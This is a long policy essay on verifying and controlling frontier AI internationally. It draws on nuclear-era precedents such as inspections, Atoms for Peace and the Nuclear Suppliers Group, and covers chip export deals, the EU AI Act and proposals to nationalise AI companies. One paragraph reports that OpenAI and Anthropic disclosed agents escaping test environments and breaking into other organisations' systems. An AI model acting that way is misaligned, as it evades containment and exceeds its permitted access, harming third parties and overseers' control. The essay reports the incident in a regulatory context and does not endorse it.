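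A cloud provider holds more secrets in its customers' data than in its own equipment, and it can't waive those customers' right to privacy. Inspection is probably easiest for chip makers. Competitors can buy Nvidia's chips and take them apart, so an inspector who counted them would learn little about their design. TSMC's manufacturing methods are extremely valuable, but inspectors could count finished chips at the gate without seeing the production line. The United States accepted something similar under the 1987 missile treaty, when Soviet inspectors monitored what left a privately operated rocket plant in Magna, Utah.

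These comparisons suggest starting inspections with chip makers and cloud providers, and asking AI developers for as little as possible. But counting chips would not reveal what the chips are used for, so inspectors would eventually need information from developers.

### Separating the proof from the secret

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better instruments can increase the risk of exposing secrets, even though they might let inspectors verify more while seeing less. He gives the example of an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. Instruments good enough to find an undeclared run can also help an analyst work out how often a laboratory starts new models, how reliable its chips are, and how quickly its country could mobilise computing power in a crisis. A rival can also store data that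 looks harmless and analyse it years later with better AI.

Daley expects this to set off a cycle. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first government fear spying more. Better AI speeds up the cycle by extracting more from the same data and by making it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer chips.

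In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political choices about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

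Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to have what he calls filterability. It must be technically possible to separate evidence of a company's compliance from its secrets, and the company must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they happen to see is not enough. The library mode on a chemical inspector's instrument and a boundary around a secret process in a fuel factory are both simple filters of this kind. Bailey's objection about the disguised pen applies to both, because a filter cannot block information that bypasses it.

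The warning must also get through the filter in time. If the legal limit for an undeclared run were 10^26 operations, the imaginary company from earlier, which trains a model on 60,000 chips, would reach it in about seven weeks.

- If a meter reports every three months whether a run has passed the limit, it reveals almost nothing else. But the report could arrive six weeks after the run has finished, when the company may already have copied the model.
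- If it reports every week whether a run has passed half the limit, the answer changes to yes by the end of the fourth week, which leaves about three weeks to respond. Over several years, these answers would also show how often the company trains a large model.
- If it reports the number of operations every hour, other governments have nearly the whole seven weeks. They can also see each breakdown, how long the engineers take to fix it, and how efficiently the company uses its chips.

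The weekly report seems a reasonable compromise, but it assumes that the meter is accurate, that it covers all the chips, and that the limit still corresponds to something dangerous. Daley concedes that filterability against a determined government is still a conjecture. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but that is far from a system that American and Chinese intelligence agencies would both trust.

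Baker is more hopeful, and thinks suitable preparation could make the problem about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. Nearly all countries have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. If engineers can develop secure ways to inspect AI chips without revealing what they process, companies will mainly have to worry about having inspectors nearby, which nuclear operators already accept. Baker's conclusion depends on engineers succeeding at this, so Baker and Daley disagree less than they seem to. Both want engineers to build and test the methods before governments need them.

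The chemical weapons negotiators escaped a cycle like Daley's by accepting fairly weak verification. They capped routine inspections of plants in the lowest categories at 20 a year for the whole United States, although a violator might go undetected for decades. They could accept that risk because one ordinary plant was unlikely to change the balance of power and members could still demand a challenge inspection. Governments could accept a similar risk for most AI, but hardly for the largest training runs, where a single missed violation might matter a great deal.

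Daley adds that monitoring appeals to both sides only when neither is sure of winning, a condition that no instrument can create. If the leading country believes that a small lead will become permanent, it has no reason to give its rival early warning.

### Auditors, testers and foreign inspectors

AI companies already allow some outside inspection. Government scientists and groups such as METR test their models, accountants check their books, and security auditors examine their data centres. Cloud providers are especially well prepared for inspection because, to bill customers, they have to measure how long each one uses their chips. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, by contrast, was so secret that its only public address was a post office box in Santa Fe.

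The chemical industry's record suggests that experience with regulation makes a treaty easier for companies to accept. At one large American company with about 50,000 employees, around 1,700 people spent most of their time collecting data for federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. A company like that could treat the treaty's reporting requirements as an addition to work it already did. Small companies without such staff found the treaty more alarming.

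But drug companies had at least as much experience with inspection, since the Food and Drug Administration regularly examines their factories and records, and they still opposed visits under the germ protocol. They trusted American officials, who must keep trade secrets under American law, far more than a team that might include someone from a competitor's country. Most AI evaluators are closer to the American officials. They usually come from a friendly country and sign confidentiality agreements, and the company can often decide what they see. They also mostly test how a finished model behaves, while a treaty inspector, possibly acting on behalf of a government that wants to overtake the company, would need to know how many chips it has and what it is training.

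A private American company also has the legal right to refuse inspectors until the government gets a search warrant, while a president can order a government weapons laboratory to admit them. The Clinton administration promised to seek warrants when companies refused inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and expected most companies to consent. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake might prefer to go to court, and a few weeks of litigation would give it enough time to finish a training run.

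Still, a mostly commercial developer is probably easier to inspect than a secret weapons laboratory. It already has to tell customers and investors a good deal about its products, and it may gain from proof that its competitors are following the rules. Inspection becomes harder as the developer takes on more military work. American officials narrowed the chemical inspections to protect military sites, not companies, and they would have the same reason to keep foreigners out of a data centre that serves the Pentagon. A company could put its military customers in separate buildings and open the rest to inspectors, much as Johnson excluded sites with direct national security significance. Other countries would then want assurance that the closed buildings were too small for a large training run, and counting the chips that go in might provide it.

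## Foreign customers and suppliers

Countries that let nuclear inspectors in usually wanted something in return. In 1946 the United States could offer little besides safety, because nobody had yet sold electricity from a reactor. American AI companies already have customers in most of the world, so a negotiator today would have much more to offer than Baruch did. But a customer that can get a similar model elsewhere does not need to accept American terms.

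### Atoms for Peace

By 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union also had the bomb. On 8 December that year President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would share it out for medicine, farming and electricity. His plan became known as Atoms for Peace. Unlike Baruch, Eisenhower did not ask anyone to give up weapons or accept worldwide inspection first. He wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

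The 1946 Act barred officials from sharing industrial uses of atomic energy. Congress replaced it in 1954 with a law that let companies own reactors and let the government share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. By the end of the decade the United States had agreements with about forty countries. It trained their engineers, helped pay for small research reactors and supplied the fuel. General Electric and Westinghouse gained export markets, and American officials had the right to inspect what the United States had supplied. Conditional supply means selling or sharing a technology only with buyers who accept controls on it, as the United States did here.

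Eisenhower's agency opened in Vienna in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency. It never became the large fuel bank he had described, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with customers they chose, but it gradually took over the inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then extended the exchange to its members. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. In CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the philanthropic adviser Longview, says most states value the agency for this help, which ranges from radiotherapy to building power plants.

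The same trade also helped countries learn to make bomb fuel, as Robichaud writes in Asterisk. At a large conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from several countries described previously secret work, including how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Canada gave India a research reactor the next year and the United States supplied the heavy water for it, both in return for a promise of peaceful use. The agency did not yet exist, so there were no international inspections. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

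Political scientists disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2012 that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had rarely gone on to get the bomb. He argued that this was partly because a country that depends on foreign fuel and reactors has a lot to lose if its suppliers catch it cheating. The two findings are compatible, since help can give a country the skills to build a bomb while giving its suppliers a way to stop it. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the buyer still needs after the first delivery, and India already had the reactor and the heavy water when it decided to test.

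### When a buyer accepts conditions

A buyer accepts the leader's conditions if the product, even with those conditions, is worth at least as much as the best alternative without them.

Suppose a country values American AI at 10, but the conditions attached to it, such as inspections and limits on use, reduce that value by 3, to 7. The country refuses the American offer if a free Chinese model is worth 8 to it, and accepts if that model is worth only 5.

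If the country refuses, the United States could still win it over. It could add something worth at least 1, such as cheap loans for a data centre, or make the inspections less burdensome. It could also persuade China to attach the same conditions. The Chinese model would then be worth 8 − 3 = 5, and the country would choose the American one. Suppliers that agree with each other can therefore secure conditions that no supplier could impose alone.

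The buyer also has to trust the seller. If the alternative is worth 5, and the country sees a one-in-four chance that Washington will cut it off before it benefits at all, the American product is worth 7.5 on average. Subtracting 3 for the conditions leaves 4.5, so the country takes the alternative.

This rule leaves out the benefit a country gets when its neighbours accept the conditions too. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no plans for a bomb and cared mainly about whether the country next door had one. The rule also assumes that the buyer wants the product for its ordinary uses. A government that wants nuclear power as cover for a weapons programme may refuse any civilian reward.

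### Competing to sell the bomb's ingredients

In the early 1970s American companies dominated the reactor business, and the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that non-Communist countries bought for power stations. It refused to sell plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which means extracting plutonium from used fuel. West Germany and France wanted a larger share of the market and were willing to sell such plants.

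Brazil had ordered its first power reactor from Westinghouse. In 1974 the American government ran short of uranium enrichment capacity, stopped signing new fuel contracts and told some foreign customers, including Brazil, that it could no longer guarantee their contracts. In June 1975 Brazil signed a deal with West Germany for up to eight reactors, together with an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. West Germany required international inspection of everything it sold, but Brazil had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the plants would teach its engineers to make bomb fuel.

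France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. The United States persuaded South Korea to cancel in January 1976 by threatening to withhold financing for a power reactor and hinting that the alliance itself might suffer. South Korea had more to lose from a break with the United States than from giving up the plant. Pakistan was harder to persuade because its government wanted a bomb. Its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get one, and in 1976 he refused Henry Kissinger's offer of attack aircraft in exchange for giving up the plant.

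By then the suppliers had begun to negotiate with one another. After the Indian test, the United States invited the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan to private talks in London, which led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. None of the seven wanted to refuse a sale and then lose it to a competitor. An AI company that slows down alone faces the same problem. In 1977 they agreed on guidelines, which they published the next year. Buyers would have to accept inspection of what they bought and promise not to use it for explosives, and suppliers would "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. France and West Germany announced that they would sign no new contracts for reprocessing plants, and in 1978 France withdrew from its deal with Pakistan.

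The guidelines were voluntary and came too late to stop the German deal with Brazil, though money troubles later stopped most of it. Brazil eventually finished one of the eight German reactors. Its navy secretly developed a different enrichment method. Pakistan built a bomb with uranium enriched using centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had stolen in the Netherlands. After agreeing on the guidelines, the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for more than a decade. It did not require buyers without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme. In 2008 it exempted India from that rule at the request of the United States, which wanted India as a partner and hoped to sell it reactors.

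So competing suppliers can agree on conditions, but the conditions weaken when a customer is important enough. The London talks were also easier than AI talks would be, because seven governments could speak for nearly every seller. Many poorer countries thought the group broke the promise of Article IV, since a few rich states had met in private to decide what everyone else could buy. Hatz notes that proposals for a club of advanced countries to run AI controls attract the same criticism.

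### Chips for Peace and the entente

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments for the United States and its allies, modeled on Eisenhower's bargain. Members would hold frontier AI developed or used on their territory to common safety standards. They would share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise get few of them. They would also keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models from non-members. Sharing the benefits compensates members for the burden of the rules, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to chips.

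The United States could not run this scheme by itself. TSMC is Taiwanese, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on its chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the supply chain. Each ally could demand something for its cooperation, as Belgium did during the Second World War. Most of the Manhattan Project's uranium came from the Belgian Congo, and in 1944 Belgium's government-in-exile obtained a promise that it could take part in any commercial use of the energy from its ore.

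O'Keefe lists possible benefits for members, including subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power and cash. These benefits differ in how much leverage the supplier keeps. A member that receives model weights or chips could leave the agreement and keep them, a danger O'Keefe acknowledges. A member that receives access to a model on American servers loses it on leaving, much as a power station eventually runs out of fuel when deliveries stop. But this access also leaves the member more dependent, so it is worth less to a government that wants to run its own systems.

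O'Keefe thinks the plan works best if companies do most frontier AI development, because states would find it harder to regulate their own military projects than their industries. He worries that states might still regulate national champions too lightly.

Robichaud raised a more basic objection in CyberScoop. A poor country could hardly have built a nuclear industry in the 1960s without foreign help, but companies already sell AI nearly everywhere, and he saw no clear market failure for an international agency to fix. Free models have since strengthened his point. The computing power needed to run the best models at scale is harder to get on the market, so a reserved share of a data centre may be a better reward than access to a chatbot.

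Dario Amodei's proposed entente would require more in return. In his 2024 essay, quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and isolate its worst adversaries. It would offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to a growing circle of countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, but Eisenhower's programme did not require Brazil or Pakistan to oppose the Soviet Union, which helped to found the International Atomic Energy Agency. For a government that trades heavily with China, joining the entente could be a far greater sacrifice than accepting inspections.

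The stick is also a poor way to win over China, whose agreement matters most. The physicist Max Tegmark raises a different objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security because nobody knows how to control the systems the winner would build. Amodei has moved some way towards cooperation. In September 2026 he wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's help, though he still wanted to keep advanced chips from it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

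### What Washington sells and on what terms

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on AI exports sorted countries into tiers. Close allies were free to buy most chips, China was nearly shut out, and the rest faced limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured keeping some version of the tiers while treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better and using chips as leverage over countries aligned with neither the United States nor China. It warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from major markets and could cause the United States to lose its lead. The Trump administration replaced the tiers with deals for individual countries.

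In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages. According to the department's International Trade Administration, the aims are to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from adversaries. Companies submitted 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November 2026 the department chose 33 groups, each of which had to offer everything from hardware and data to models, security and applications. American diplomats will present these packages to foreign governments, and the sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

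A programme like this could carry safety conditions, but its purpose is to increase sales. Critics doubt that it achieves even its strategic aims. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* similarly argues that companies may prefer rich customers to strategically important ones. Atoms for Peace had less of this problem because, in its early years, the government chose the customers and bore much of the cost.

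On 23 November the United States agreed to let Qatar buy up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. The national AI company may have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), buyers must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are, and American officials will monitor compliance. Qatar accepted these terms because it had no comparable source for so many chips. This is the kind of conditional supply O'Keefe would want, except that the announced conditions are meant to keep the chips from other people and include no safety tests for models trained in Qatar. Placing two-thirds of the chips in American-run data centres gives the United States more control than it had over the reactors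 it exported in the 1950s.

Eight days earlier the Commerce Department had issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule is meant to bring the controls on remote use into line with those on shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Sellers with pending or ongoing deals have 90 days to get a licence, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The five countries will have to decide whether American chips are still worth the trouble. For now they probably are, since Xi would hardly have asked Trump to loosen chip controls in September if Chinese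 chips were just as good.

Washington has less power to set terms for models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). An official said Anthropic had shown "recklessness" in its response to concerns about Fable's weaknesses (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards.

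*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the order was hard to sustain while customers could get similar abilities elsewhere. That is plausible, but the government got the safeguards, so the order can also count as a success. Its effect on foreign customers was probably worse. A hospital in Delhi that relied on Fable learned that an American official could shut Fable off overnight over a dispute that did not involve the hospital. Just Security says India is already hedging against relying on American technology because American export rules have become less predictable. Brazil reacted similarly in 1975, after the United States stopped guaranteeing its fuel.

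### Free models from China

Chinese developers have made the alternative much better, since their best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by only about three months. In the example, this raises the value of the alternative from 5 towards 8. China is trying to get its cheap models widely used around the world, as ABC News reports, while American companies try to stay ahead at the frontier.

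American companies use Chinese models too. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on this after a seven-month investigation. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely such models have spread.

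The Republican chairmen of the two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare this to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment in American telephone networks, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They expect China to use the popularity of its models to make customers dependent on them, and cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some developers have already changed their licences to require certain large users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months.

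The Huawei comparison is weaker than it looks. A telephone company needs spare parts and software updates from the manufacturer, but Alibaba has given its Qwen model away, so Airbnb can keep running the version it has whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government does. China would gain leverage only over companies that need the next version, and those could switch to another developer if they had a few months to prepare. The chairmen have better reason to worry about the separate risk of a hidden flaw in a model.

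Free Chinese models weaken American leverage much more than they create Chinese leverage. If an American company won't accept conditions on using an American model when a free one is good enough, a government in Africa or South-East Asia probably won't either. The chairmen want the United States to develop competitive open models of its own, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also called for more of them, which could win customers back from Alibaba. But an American model that anyone can download is no better than a Chinese one as a reward for accepting controls, because countries that refuse the controls can download it too.

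Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are right about costs, since the chairmen themselves found that price was among the main reasons for using the models.

Supplying AI models without conditions can also expose other countries to attack. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea would gain from a rule that kept dangerous hacking abilities out of free models, even if the rule also limited what its own companies could download. A government considering an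 agreement on dangerous abilities would weigh this protection along with the price of the software. China's banks need the same protection, which is the best reason to think that China might one day agree to common conditions, as rival nuclear suppliers did in London.

### Safety or denial

In July 2026 China also launched an organisation around its own offer, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. It resembles the benefit-sharing half of Atoms for Peace, but nothing in China's pitch suggests that members would have to accept inspections in return.

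Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September against letting safety measures become "instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg also reports. Suppliers had denied Pakistan nuclear technology before. In 1976 Canada stopped supplying fuel for a power reactor it had built in Karachi because Pakistan would not accept wider controls, and two years later France backed out of supplying a reprocessing plant. Pakistan did want a bomb, as the suppliers believed, but the Karachi reactor was under international inspection and Pakistan had kept the promises it made when buying it. Pakistani engineers learned to make the fuel themselves, and Canada lost its influence over them.

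Whether the charge is fair to American policy depends on whether a country can earn access by meeting the conditions. Qatar can get the chips if it guards them and checks its customers. China has no such option, because the chip controls exist to slow its progress and Washington has not offered to lift them in return for any safety measure. In his September essay, Amodei defends the same controls as part of a plan for safety, so a Pakistani diplomat can reasonably say that safety and denial have become hard to tell apart. American officials could answer that China would use the chips for weapons. That is a serious reason for the controls, but no inspection of Chinese laboratories is likely to remove it.

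A written promise would help to meet the complaint. The United States could specify the tests and security requirements a country must meet to get chips, and commit to supplying any country that meets them, except those it names as military rivals. It would lose some freedom to change the terms later. Article IV had the same purpose, but it still left suppliers considerable room to refuse.

### A regulator in Brussels

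Customers can impose conditions too. The European Union, with about 450 million people, is one of the largest markets for AI. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which the imaginary cluster of 60,000 training chips would reach in about five days.

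The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, which is roughly OpenAI's current rate, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's law.

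Los Alamos had no customers in Europe and answered to no foreign regulator. Britain came closest to having a say, through a 1943 agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain had this right as a partner in the project, and gave it up in January 1948. The European Commission, by contrast, has power over OpenAI because Europeans buy its products.

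The Commission may soon use that power. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. A foreign authority may thus be able to compel answers that Washington can only request under its voluntary testing agreements.

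The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the escapes. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to deal with risks that arise from "development" as well as from sale and use. If the exemption applies, the Commission will have great power over the products Europeans can buy but very little over the experiments that worry it most. The Act also excludes military uses.

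A company can leave Europe, and it will stay if its European sales, less the cost of the rules, are worth more than it would earn by withdrawing. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it withheld from European customers a model that could process images. Withdrawing would cost OpenAI and Anthropic much more, because they depend on subscriptions and fees. A Chinese developer that gives its models away has little European revenue to protect, so the European Commission's threats work best on the American companies that are already easiest to reach.

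In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. European developers and data centres depend on American chips, so if the Commission sets safety conditions on OpenAI's access to the European market, the White House can threaten to withhold chips unless the Commission drops those conditions.

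## Whether a government takeover would help

If the US government owned the companies that build frontier AI, it could stop a training run, guard model weights as it guards weapons designs, and carry out whatever it promised China. Private ownership makes each of these harder, so some writers and politicians want the state to take over. But Truman's government owned the bomb and still failed to get an agreement on international control. People also often mean quite different things by nationalising AI.

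### Five arrangements

Full nationalisation would give the government the companies' model weights, chips and data centres, and would probably forbid anyone else to build frontier models. In a single state-directed project, the government would choose a goal and hire companies as contractors to pursue it. The government could instead buy a stake in a company and become one shareholder among many. Under strict licensing, companies would keep their models but need permission to train or release the most dangerous ones. In an international consortium, several governments would own or direct a developer together.

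| Arrangement | Who owns the models | Secrecy | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The government | Officials can classify everything | Ends at home, continues abroad |
| State-directed project | The government owns what the project makes | High inside the project | Continues outside it, unless Congress bans rival work |
| Government stake | Private shareholders and the state | Little change | Little change |
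| Strict licensing | Companies | Officials learn more, the public may not | Continues within limits |
| International consortium | Several governments, perhaps through companies | Members share secrets, so more people can leak them | Ends among members if they ban rival projects |

A stake would do the least for international control, and might even hurt it. When the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, it did not get a seat on the board. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed public ownership of half of each large AI company, and Trump said that on economics he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. Half of OpenAI would be worth $700 billion at its recent valuation of $1.4 trillion. If a treaty then reduced the company's value by a tenth,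 the Treasury would lose $70 billion on paper, which is a reason for the government not to sign. Companies offer shares because they expect to get back more in favourable policies, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. (This Sanders is Nathan, who writes about AI with the security expert Bruce Schneier.)

### From a commission's report to the Genesis Mission

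In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give their supplies a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of ordinary military and civilian ones.

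The report, which all twelve commissioners approved, proposed a programme that would have paid companies without taking them over. General Groves's contractors, by contrast, ran government-owned plants.

The Energy Department, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, embraced the comparison between that project and AI development. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The department also posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

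That November, Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order requires the Energy Department to combine government supercomputers, cloud computing and federal scientific data into one platform. Researchers will use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The aim is to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*.

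Genesis is a research programme and falls far short of a takeover. Companies join by agreement, and the department must set policies to protect their trade secrets and decide who owns new inventions. The order gives officials no authority over the models that OpenAI or Google build for themselves. It also set no budget, as Scientific American pointed out. In October 2026 the department announced $159 million in new second-phase awards (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), about as much as OpenAI spends in 17 hours at its third-quarter rate.

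The money is also spread thinly. The first year's awards went to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* criticizes the program for having 26 goals when the Manhattan Project had one. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who runs the mission, describes his aim as an "Internet of Science" and has had to deny reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission. A commentary in the South China Morning Post says that the American state owned the Manhattan Project but is "a mere tenant" in Genesis.

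### Seizing the companies or leaving them alone

In March 2026 Altman said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, as reported in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that nationalisation didn't seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, was more worried. In June he said he had been telling technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized", Fortune (2026) reported.

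The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not own. Some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out. He replied in November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

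An attempt by the government to take over AI companies would probably fail. The Defense Production Act once let presidents requisition property, but this power lapsed in 1953. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without relying on any statute, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. Congress could pass a new law, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for what it takes. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or some $35 billion in today's money, and OpenAI's valuation is about forty times that.

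A government takeover would be cheaper after a market crash. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a takeover at that point and hope that public ownership would align the models with democratic values rather than corporate profits. But by then a company's best staff might have left, and Google and Meta, which have other income, would still be privately owned.

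Adam Thierer opposes every form of government takeover in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and thinks both replace market competition with political decisions about which firms and technical approaches to support. He expects reviews and licences to protect existing firms until AI becomes a regulated monopoly, and notes that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. David Sacks has also warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax", according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

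Thierer is probably right that a state monopoly would innovate less. People who want to slow frontier AI might see this as an advantage, but it would also shrink the American lead and leave the United States with less to offer in a negotiation.

Most of this debate concerns jobs, profits and power inside the United States. As a step towards international control, a takeover depends on three claims:

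1. One owner can stop, because it has no competitor at home that would take its customers.
2. One owner can keep secrets, so the lead lasts long enough to bargain with.
3. One owner can sign an agreement and carry it out.

### Could one owner stop?

The earlier example of companies A and B partly supports the first claim. A government that owned both would add their payoffs together, giving 3 + 3 = 6 if both slow down, 4 + 0 = 4 if one races and 1 + 1 = 2 if both race. It would therefore slow both down without needing a fine. But it would have to own every serious competitor. If it took over OpenAI and Anthropic but left Google private, all three would still be racing.

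Including the foreign company changes the answer. If A and B both slow down, the foreign company takes 2 from each, which leaves the government with 6 − 4 = 2. If the government closes A and races with B, it still gets 4. So a single owner that cares only about these payoffs would merge its laboratories and race, which is more or less what the commission recommended in 2024.

A government might weigh the danger to its citizens more heavily than a company does, and so slow down. But Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead even though he had no competitor at home. A takeover also wouldn't stop Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot, or recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

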